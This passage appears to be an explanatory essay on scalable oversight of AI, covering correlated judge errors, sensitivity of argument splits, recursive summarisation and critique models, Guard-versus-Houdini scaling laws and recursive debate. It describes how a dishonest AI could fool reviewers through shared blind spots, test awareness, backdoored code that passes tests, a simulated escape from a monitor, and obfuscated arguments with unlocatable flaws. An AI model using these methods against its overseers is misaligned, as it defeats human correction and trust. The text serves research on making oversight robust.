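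Mixing strong and weak models did produce more independent errors. Adding five small open models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate, at 93.3%, so an overseer shouldn't choose judges for independence alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both the judges' accuracy and the mistakes they share.

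Human judges have the same problem. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in human answers from systematic error. A protocol can overcome noise by sampling enough answers, but it has to withstand systematic error in some other way.

Shared blind spots are especially dangerous with a dishonest agent. In the invented example, only 5% of cases fool every reviewer, but an agent that knows which cases those are can use only those, and the panel will always be wrong. Training can have a similar effect without any intent to deceive, because it may remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.

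The same thing can happen with the evidence for different subclaims. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous AI system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten work only when the system doesn't realise it is being tested, and there is a 10% chance that it realises, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that recursive reward modelling and debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence of this kind.

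### Sensitivity: how many subclaims have to be false

An overseer can also look for a way to split the question so that a few mistakes won't change the conclusion. Suppose 14 of 21 studies support a drug, and the claim is that most of them do. A checker who is right about each study 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get the majority wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If the claim instead had 21 steps that must all be true, a single mistake could change the conclusion, and the same checker would make at least one 66% of the time.

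Sensitivity (ρ) is high if one or two false subclaims could make the conclusion false, and low if it would take many. If the conclusion is false, an overseer who checks one subclaim at random, with the best choice of probabilities, has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define ρ as a quantity from theoretical computer science called fractional block sensitivity. Let f be the aggregation rule and z₁, …, z_q the claimed answers to the q subclaims. A set B of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing exactly the answers in B would change the result of f. Give every sensitive block a weight w_B of at least 0, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight the blocks can have:

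ρ = max Σ_B w_B, with Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i

If the blocks didn't overlap, ρ would be the number of separate ways to overturn the conclusion. When they do overlap, the fractional weights prevent overcounting.

Equivalently, ρ is the smallest possible sum of weights tᵢ ≥ 0, one for each subclaim, such that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. Using weights that achieve this minimum, the overseer picks subclaim i to check with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the result. Their weights add up to at least 1, so the chance of picking one of them is at least 1/ρ.

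The table shows three cases with 99 subclaims. The last column assumes that every check gives the right verdict and that the overseer never checks the same subclaim twice.

| Claim | Fewest false subclaims if the conclusion is false | ρ | Chance that one check picks a false subclaim | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims are true | 1 of 99 | 99 | 1% | 95 |
| Most papers agree, and 66 of 99 are said to | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 26% | 10 |
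| Most papers agree, and 50 of 99 are said to | 1 of 50 | 50 | 2% | 48 |

When all q subclaims must hold, one false subclaim makes the whole claim false, so ρ = q. When two thirds of a large number of papers supposedly support a claim, the majority can be wrong only if at least a quarter of those supporters (a sixth of all the papers) are misreported, so ρ is about 4. With 50 supporters out of 99, one misreported paper reverses the majority, and the overseer may have to check nearly all 50 to find it. Both of these last two cases use majority rule, so ρ depends on the claimed answers as well as on the rule.

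An overseer who can make only a few checks should therefore prefer a split with low ρ, especially if the checks are unreliable. If each check is wrong 5% of the time, a single check on a sound argument raises an objection 5% of the time. On a false conclusion with ρ = 99, it raises one as little as 5.9% of the time, so an objection is almost no evidence that the conclusion is false. With ρ = 3.9, it raises one at least 28% of the time.

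Sensitivity also limits how far errors can spread. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that ρ can equivalently be defined in terms of error. If each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For the 21 drug studies, ρ is 3.5, so checkers who are wrong 5% of the time can get the majority wrong at most 17.5% of the time, even if their mistakes coincide in the worst way. For 20 steps that must all be true, the same 5% error rate gives a limit of 100%, which offers no protection.

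In a deeper tree, the limit grows by a factor of ρ at each level. With three levels and ρ = 4, an error rate of 0.1% at the leaves can become at most 6.4% at the top. The chance that a random path down the tree ends at a false leaf shrinks at the same rate, to 1 in ρᵈ for a tree with d levels, or 1 in 64 in this example. In the Bun tree, where each split has 12 parts that must all be sound, the chance is 1 in 1,728, no better than opening a file at random. Li and colleagues proved that if the overseer can learn about the leaves only by asking for human judgements on them, no method can work with far fewer than ρᵈ judgements.

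### Correct arguments that stay fragile

For some true conclusions, no one can find a low-sensitivity argument. A mathematical proof usually needs every step, and the claim that Bun's port deletes every expired token is false if a single deletion is missing. An overseer who insists on low ρ, as some debate rules require, will have to reject some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this in order to avoid being fooled by false arguments with the same structure.

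Switching to a majority rule would lower ρ, but a port with one dangerous file would then pass.

Adding evidence under each step doesn't lower ρ. Suppose each of the 20 steps rests on three pieces of evidence instead of one, and at least two of the three must hold. If a checker misjudges 5% of the pieces, independently, the chance of rejecting a sound argument falls from 64% to about 14%. But there are now 60 pieces to check, and two false ones under the same step are enough to break the argument, so ρ rises from 20 to 30 and a single check is slightly less likely to find a deliberate flaw.

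A high ρ matters much less when a machine can check every step. A formal proof fails if any one of its steps does, but software checks them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and low-sensitivity arguments for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This division doesn't cover claims that are both fragile and a matter of judgement, such as a safety case in which every one of a dozen informal assumptions must hold. The overseer has to examine all dozen, and one wrong verdict can still decide the result.

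## Overseers helped by other models: summaries and critiques at each level

An overseer who must examine a dozen fragile assumptions can ask a model for help, but then needs to know that the help is sound. To address this, recursive oversight starts with a helper whose work a person can judge unaided and builds up from there.

In Bun's case, a person can check whether a model has correctly described one short function. The person can then use a set of these descriptions to judge a second model's account of how a whole file treats login tokens, and use such accounts to judge a third model's comparison of the old program with the new.

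### The induction argument

Leike and colleagues compare the reasoning to a mathematical proof by induction, which has two parts:

- Base case: a person can judge the work of agent A₁ unaided, and can therefore train it to do what they want.
- Inductive step: if Aₖ₋₁ does what the person wants, the person can use its help to judge Aₖ, and can therefore train Aₖ to do what they want too.

If both parts hold, the person can trust every agent in the series, however far its abilities exceed their own. The inductive step requires the help to be easier to judge than the work. This is plausible for a research paper, where checking that the experiments ran correctly takes less skill than designing them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where it may fail. To judge a plan for solving climate change, a person may need answers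 to hard economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

Even when each helper's task is easier, the argument can break in two places. One is inherited error. Suppose a person with a perfect helper would still misjudge a share δ of cases, and each mistake by the helper causes c further mistakes at the next level. The error rate at level k is then roughly

eₖ = δ + c·eₖ₋₁, with e₁ = δ

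With δ = 1% and c = ½, the error rate never exceeds 2%. With c = 1, it reaches 10% after ten levels, and with c = 2, it reaches 63% after six. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow or shrink in practice. They suggest limiting errors by using several agents at once, or by training agents to look for earlier mistakes.

The argument also fails if a relevant question is missing from every level, such as whether an AI-written novel copies passages from another book. The novel could then be plagiarised even if every helper answered its questions correctly and eₖ was zero on everything measured. Adding more levels won't fix this unless one of them includes that question.

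### Books summarised from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried the approach on whole books, mostly novels. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with supervision from people who had not read the books.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words), and the model summarised each one. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries for the model to summarise again, and usually repeated this for two more levels, until one summary covered the book. For context, the model also read as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit in its input.

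At each point in the tree, labellers (people paid to write and rate examples) either wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two written by the model. They judged a summary only against the text the model had summarised. At the top of the tree, that text was a few other summaries, perhaps a thousand words condensed from a hundred thousand. This was much faster than working from the whole book, which took a labeller more than 12 hours to read and another hour to summarise, over 50 times as long as one task in the tree.

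For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got those scores too, but scored much higher on average.

Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from level to level. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the final raters had read the book and could notice mistakes that labellers inside the tree could not see.

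One such mistake was in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model called it a marriage proposal. A labeller one level up, who saw only summaries, would have had good reason to prefer a summary that kept the proposal. Labellers above the leaves inherited the error, and none of them had the job of checking a summary against the book.

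Importance can get lost in the same way as meaning. A model trained only to imitate human examples produced nine summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The highest-rated one devotes two of its eight sentences to a woman named Laura with breast cancer and never mentions the election that Obama won. Laura's story may well have mattered in its own chapter. Conversely, Wu and colleagues point out that love or resentment can build up through details that are each too small for a chapter summary.

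Feedback from the upper levels seems to have added little. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. The last model Wu and colleagues trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. They don't know exactly why, but one difficulty is that every round of training changes the summaries that the next level works from.

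They would have preferred to let labellers go back to the original text whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They didn't, partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is no longer a constraint. The tree makes such checks fairly easy, because a person who doubts an isolated fact can trace it down to the passage it came from, but a labeller would trace the marriage proposal only if they already doubted it.

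### Helpers that point out flaws

A helper can criticise the work instead of condensing it, and the overseer then has to decide only whether each criticism is right. Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People who also saw eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt or edit, found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone.

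People who read a list of objections might accept bad ones. To test for this, the researchers had writers plant a flaw in some summaries and later check whether readers had found it. Readers with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help. The writers considered 71% of the objections from helped readers valid, compared with 73% from unhelped readers, so the help made people more thorough without making them much less careful.

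Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model that can detect a bad answer can explain what is wrong with it. They compared two ways of picking the better of two answers by the same model. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with a person judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better answers, the model has detected something that its critiques leave out.

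That happened with summaries, where larger models did not narrow the gap, and with a type of logic puzzle. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, however, the critiques worked better than the estimates. Some of the hidden information may be of little use to an overseer. For example, the model might rate a summary as flawed because it recognises the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, without having found one in that summary. Even so, if a model rates an answer as probably flawed but gives no valid objection, somebody should look more closely.

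In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code. They trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 and also now well out of date, to critique short programs written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program, described it, and then rated critiques of the altered program. The planted bug gave them a known answer to compare the critiques with. Without planted bugs, raters agreed less and the resulting critics were much worse.

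Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more trivial complaints than they did. Reviewers who edited its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims than it did, but more than reviewers working without it.

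McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. CriticGPT both chose which answers got a second look and told the reviewer what to look for, so the comparison mixes two effects, though an overseer would benefit from both.

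The programs were all short and self-contained, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. They therefore did not test any flaw split between two files, like the invented one in Bun. They also describe critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and did not know whether a second step would work.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, measured what happens when people critique other people's critiques. A critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, comments on them and gives their own answer. At the next level, another person reads two such critiques along with the original answers, and so on. The 32 participants had university degrees, and each test had 64 questions.

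The figures in the table are the percentages of questions that people got right. People wrote everything in the first five rows. In the last four, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 wrote all the earlier levels, and a person judged only the final step.

| Test, and who wrote the earlier levels | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading, people | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
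| School mathematics, people | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Chinese reading, people | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Figure puzzles, people | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | – |
| Civil service exam, people | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | – |
| Harder mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Harder mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Harder English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
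| Harder English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people wrote all the answers and critiques, accuracy rose at every level. But each level also involves more people, and larger groups are more accurate even without critiques. On the mathematics questions, a majority vote among seven separate answers was right 85.9% of the time, which accounts for about 20 of the 27 percentage points gained between answering alone and the last level.

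Wen, Lou and colleagues report such votes for equal amounts of work, and the advantage of going up a level shrinks to a small one. A critique of critiques gained between zero and 2.6 questions out of 64 compared with a vote among three first-level critics. The evidence that critiques get easier to judge at each level is therefore much weaker than it appears from the table.

Nearly all the benefit of AI-written material came from the first level. On average across the four settings, people got 39% of questions right alone, 62% after reading two AI answers, and 64% at each of the next two levels. The last level lowered accuracy in three of the four settings, but only by one to three questions. The test also left out questions that the model always got wrong, the ones where an overseer most needs a critic to disagree.

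Inherited error is easier to see when models work without people. When Qwen2.5-14B read one right and one wrong answer, its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both answers were wrong, it did so 1.1% of the time. Google's Gemma2-9B recovered from two wrong answers 13.6% of the time, from two wrong critiques 4.8% of the time, and at the next level 2.7% of the time. These are small models from 2024, and stronger ones probably recover more often, but a critic that mostly chooses between the answers it reads can't correct a mistake they share.

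Later work trains models to check critiques. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that learned to grade mathematical proofs by matching experts' scores. It could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. The developers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to train a similar model, which then rewards good critiques on data where people recorded only which answer was better. This improved results on seven benchmarks.

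Both methods start from human judgements of the work or of the critiques. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) goes further and instructs its meta-verifier to grade strictly against expert annotations, not to judge the proof independently. This is a sensible way to train a checker and strengthens the base case of the induction, but it doesn't test the inductive step, where the experts can no longer supply the right answer.

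### When the person follows the helper

The inductive step also assumes that the person contributes some judgement. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) promotes a test called sandwiching, in which non-experts answer questions with help from a model that knows more than they do, and their answers are later checked against experts' answers. On two sets of hard questions, non-experts did surprisingly well just by chatting with a model.

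Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier results that seemed to support a simple protocol of this kind in *Confirmation Bias*. They suggest that people probably gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This gives good results as long as the model is usually right, but on questions the overseer can't answer, they repeat every mistake the model makes, so c in the equation above is at least 1.

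In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, participants researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers stress that they tested only simple protocols, so the result doesn't count against recursive oversight in general.

A shared critique can also make several overseers less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI critique of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish much, but an overseer who wants independent opinions should probably collect them before sharing the critique.

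The same trial had an AI infer ratings from the conference reviewers' written comments. It inferred a 6 from the comments of the reviewer who gave a 3. Either the AI misread the comments or the reviewer left out the main objection. The omission would be a human version of the gap that Saunders and colleagues found.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about code and logic tasks, recommends checking, before relying on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and whether the judge treats a critique as something to verify or as testimony. In its experiments, the critic's first message provided most of the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference.

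### How many steps to take

If each step can fail, an overseer has to decide how many to use. A few large steps leave each helper far weaker than the model it has to judge, while many small ones give more chances to fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turn this into a calculation. They treat each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do, and the Guard wins with probability

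p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are their ratings at that particular game. These depend on general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that a model's rating at the game is flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

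Suppose the final Houdini is Δ points above the first Guard in general ability. With n steps, the first Guard faces a model that is Δ/n points stronger. If the Guard wins, that model becomes the next Guard, and it faces another that is Δ/n points stronger again. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. If ratings at the game rise point for point with general ability, and the Guard would have an advantage of a points over a Houdini of equal ability, the formula reduces to

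P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400)]⁻ⁿ

The table applies this to a gap of Δ = 400, where people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 10 times out of 11.

| Steps (n) | No Guard advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 47.9% | 92.4% |

A few extra steps help when the game favours the Guard, and they help more when the gap is wide. Otherwise, extra steps lower the chance of success. When the gap and the Guard's advantage are both 800 points, one step succeeds half the time and five steps succeed 88% of the time. Engels and colleagues find the best number of steps, n, by trying every value from 1 to 20. They also prove that as the Guard's advantage becomes very large, the best n approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about 2.3 for a gap Δ of 400 points.

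To see how real models compare, they had language models available in early 2025 play four games, and fitted lines to the results:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy through discussion.
- In Debate, a judge picks between two debaters who defend opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
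- In Wargames, Houdini acts the part of an AI trying to escape from a company, the Guard acts as its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard gained more from general ability than Houdini did, so later steps were easier and the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, Houdini gained more, and two steps were best only when the gap was in a middle range. Stronger Houdinis succeeded there mainly because more of their backdoors worked; the working ones were no harder to spot.

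At a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fall further for wider gaps. A judge who guesses between two debaters is right half the time, so the higher rate for Debate is close to chance.

No one ran a whole chain of steps in any of these games. The estimates come from single games and depend on several assumptions:

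- The straight lines continue beyond the models tested, and Chatbot Arena ratings are a fair measure of general ability.
- A model told to play a deceiver behaves like one that really wants to deceive.
- The steps are independent. If a small undetected fault in one helper makes the next step harder, the true success rate is lower. If the same cases are easy or hard at every step, it is higher, because the successes tend to coincide.
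- Winning the game makes the stronger model trustworthy. Catching a backdoor is useful, but somebody still has to train the model not to write backdoors, and the calculation gives no separate chance of failure for that.

The 10% figures are therefore poor predictions of how recursive oversight would fare. It matters more that the probabilities multiply, as they did in the 20-step argument. Even if people could train each new generation of models safely 90% of the time, the chance of seven successes in a row would be only 48%.

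## Checking one branch of an argument: recursive debate and its failure

In a chain of helpers, every helper has to be reliable. Debate replaces the trusted helper with a rival that has a reason to find flaws. In recursive debate, one AI system (the defender) splits its claim into parts, and another (the challenger) picks the part it disputes. The defender then splits that part, and the process repeats until the disputed part is small enough for a person to judge. Whoever is right about that last part wins the debate.

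In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues use an example about prime numbers. Suppose the defender claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8.

1. The defender says that 5 of them are no larger than 10 and 4 are larger. The challenger disputes the 5, since only 2, 3, 5 and 7 qualify.
2. The defender says that 3 of those 5 are no larger than 5, and 2 lie from 6 to 10. The challenger disputes the 2.
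3. The judge looks at the numbers from 6 to 10 and finds one prime, 7. The defender loses.

The judge has looked at five numbers instead of 20. In each round the judge also checks that the parts add up (5 + 4 = 9, then 3 + 2 = 5).

If the parts together imply the larger claim and that claim is false, at least one part must be false. A challenger who knows which part is false at each level can trace the error to the lowest level. If the defender has told the truth throughout, the challenger loses whichever part it picks.

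### Twenty rounds for a million steps

The same method works for a long computation. Suppose a program runs for T steps and the defender makes a false claim about the result. The defender has to state what was in the computer's memory halfway through. At least one half of the run must then contain a wrong step, and the challenger picks that half. After k rounds, the disputed stretch is T/2ᵏ steps long, so narrowing it to a single step takes log₂ T rounds, which is 10 for a thousand steps, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. Twenty rounds would narrow a dispute about Bun's port from a million added lines to one, provided the flaw was in a single line.

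Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2018 to work out which problems debate could solve in principle. They showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who does only a moderate amount of work can get the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching a moderately long debate. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Moderate" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. The computer's running time can grow much faster, for example by doubling with every extra digit in the question. Without debaters, the same judge could solve only a class of problems that is thought to be far smaller.

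For example, about 10⁶⁰ numbers have up to 200 binary digits. To settle how many of them are prime, the judge would follow 200 rounds of addition and then test one number.

The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a suitable debate, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. This bound does not limit how much work the debaters have to do.

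### The challenger has to know where the flaw is

The PSPACE result assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always knows which part is false. Real systems have limited computing power. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes of up to 200 binary digits would take on the order of 10³⁰ steps. A challenger who can't do that count may be sure the total is wrong but not know which half to dispute.

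Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they treated that assumption as something to test by experiment.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" nearly met the assumption. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters explored 10,000 continuations before each move and could test every one on the judge. The honest side's win rate also fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a false digit at the start.

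### Physics puzzles and slippery words

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues tested debate at OpenAI with human participants. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers before a judge who didn't understand it. One of the debaters had to defend a wrong answer. In one puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

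Free-form debates were unreliable even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore made the debates recursive. Each side made a few short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. To make the test harder, they let the dishonest debater choose the objection.

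Some dishonest arguments consisted of true claims that together gave a false impression. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes a rule to counter this, which let debaters also dispute whether the claims in a round supported the answer.

Ambiguous wording was harder to deal with. Suppose the defender in the prime example had said there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". If the challenger disputes the 2, the defender can reply that it meant 5 and 7. If the challenger then objects that this counts 5 twice, the defender can reply that "between" excludes 5. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one step and the ice alone in another. Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so the honest debater had little room to explain the switch.

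The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets the challenger question a copy of the defender from the moment the defender made the statement. That copy has no record of which part the challenger later disputed, so it can't fit its answer to the attack. If the challenger asks what "between 5 and 10" means, neither reading works, because including 5 makes the two groups overlap and excluding it leaves only one prime in the second group. If several copies give different answers, the challenger can show the judge the contradiction.

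Cross-examination is easy to arrange with an AI model, which can answer from the earlier part of the debate alone. Human debaters needed substitutes, such as a teammate who had seen only that part. In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes problems whose intermediate steps are too large to describe to the judge. This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

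Cross-examination catches a debater who changes their story, but it doesn't help when the story is consistent and contains an error that neither side can find. Beth Barnes ran into this while arguing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The opposing argument relied on Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

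### A lie that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano called such cases obfuscated arguments and illustrated them with prime numbers. An example with a small number shows how such an argument works and why it fails when the challenger can search every part.

If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation proves that 91 has a factor other than 1 and itself, but it does not show what that factor is.

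Suppose a dishonest defender claims that 91 is prime. If 91 weren't prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, about 9.5. The defender therefore makes four claims: no factor from 2 to 3, none from 4 to 5, none from 6 to 7, and none from 8 to 9. The challenger tries all eight numbers, finds that 7 × 13 = 91, and disputes the claim about 6 and 7. The judge then only needs to divide 91 by 7.

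We can replace 91 with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can still run this kind of test in a fraction of a second, so both debaters know that the number has factors. The defender divides the candidates into q intervals, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, and claims that each one contains no factor. If the intervals stop at the square root, exactly one of these claims is false. The defender can also set the boundaries so that the factor seems equally likely to be in any interval.

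To win, the challenger has to pick the false interval in every round. A reliable way of doing that would also be a way of factoring the number: find the half that contains the factor, split it, find the right half again, and after about a thousand rounds only one candidate is left. Widely used encryption has long relied on this being infeasible. (If someone found a fast way to factor, a dishonest defender would need a different hard problem.)

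A challenger who guesses has a 1 in q chance of picking the false interval in each round. With two intervals per round, the chance of picking the false one in all 20 rounds is about one in a million. The debate will almost certainly end at a candidate that doesn't divide the number. The judge will correctly accept the liar's claim that it doesn't, and so award the liar the debate.

If the rules let the challenger win by showing that the conclusion is false, without finding the bad step, a dishonest challenger could attack an honest argument in the same way, by insisting that the proof behind the primality test contains a mistake somewhere. In this example the honest side can reasonably reply that somebody would have found a mistake, because checking the proof is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. They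 were more worried about their physics puzzles, where they saw no such obvious difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it's the first, and if A is true, it's the second, so nobody can tell which without settling A. The defender can split both claims again in the same way, using new statements, to get four claims of which one is false. Ten levels of splitting give 1,024 leaves with a single false one among them. A judge who checks 100 leaves at random will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time, and will find nothing wrong in an honest argument of the same size 100% of the time. (All the leaves must be true for F to follow, so the argument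 has the highest possible sensitivity.)

Honest arguments about the physics puzzles were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly expanded two of them to about 30 claims each. On the final claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

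The evidence from these trials is suggestive but limited. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they give no win rates and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. It is also unclear how often AI systems trained to win debates would discover the strategy, though it is simple enough that I expect some would.

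Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust a long, fragile argument only if a debater could have written it out and checked it in full. This restriction loses most of the expected benefit of the 2018 result and excludes much of what experts know. A physicist may be right to be 90% sure of an answer because of long experience with similar problems, yet be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can judge. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness. A question may be split into subquestions that the model can't answer, and people can't always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

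### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the defender write out every step at the start, so that no error can be in a part that is still unwritten. The challenger reads the whole argument and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

A defender who claims that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write out a division for each of roughly 10³⁰⁸ candidates, which is impossible. A defender who claims it isn't prime can write out the remainder test, which takes about 2,000 squarings, along with a proof that the test works, and the challenger can check every line.

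"Doubly efficient" means that the method requires little work from both the debaters and the judge. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, only slightly more than the task itself, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The honest debater always wins when every question put to a person has one fixed answer.

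People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version of debate for uncertain judgements. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. It has to estimate what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If the challenger disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study. The defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to the estimate.

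This version also solves a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. When a process involves chance, a dishonest defender could choose the outcomes, for example by reporting that a thousand coin tosses all came up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so the challenger has no single step to dispute. In the 2023 protocol, each debater gets a random number from a separate copy of the other, and the sum of the two numbers decides the outcome, so neither side can choose it alone.

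The guarantee is weaker when human judgements are uncertain. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" can change by at most Kε, where K is a number that limits how sensitive the result is to the human answers. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below √T.

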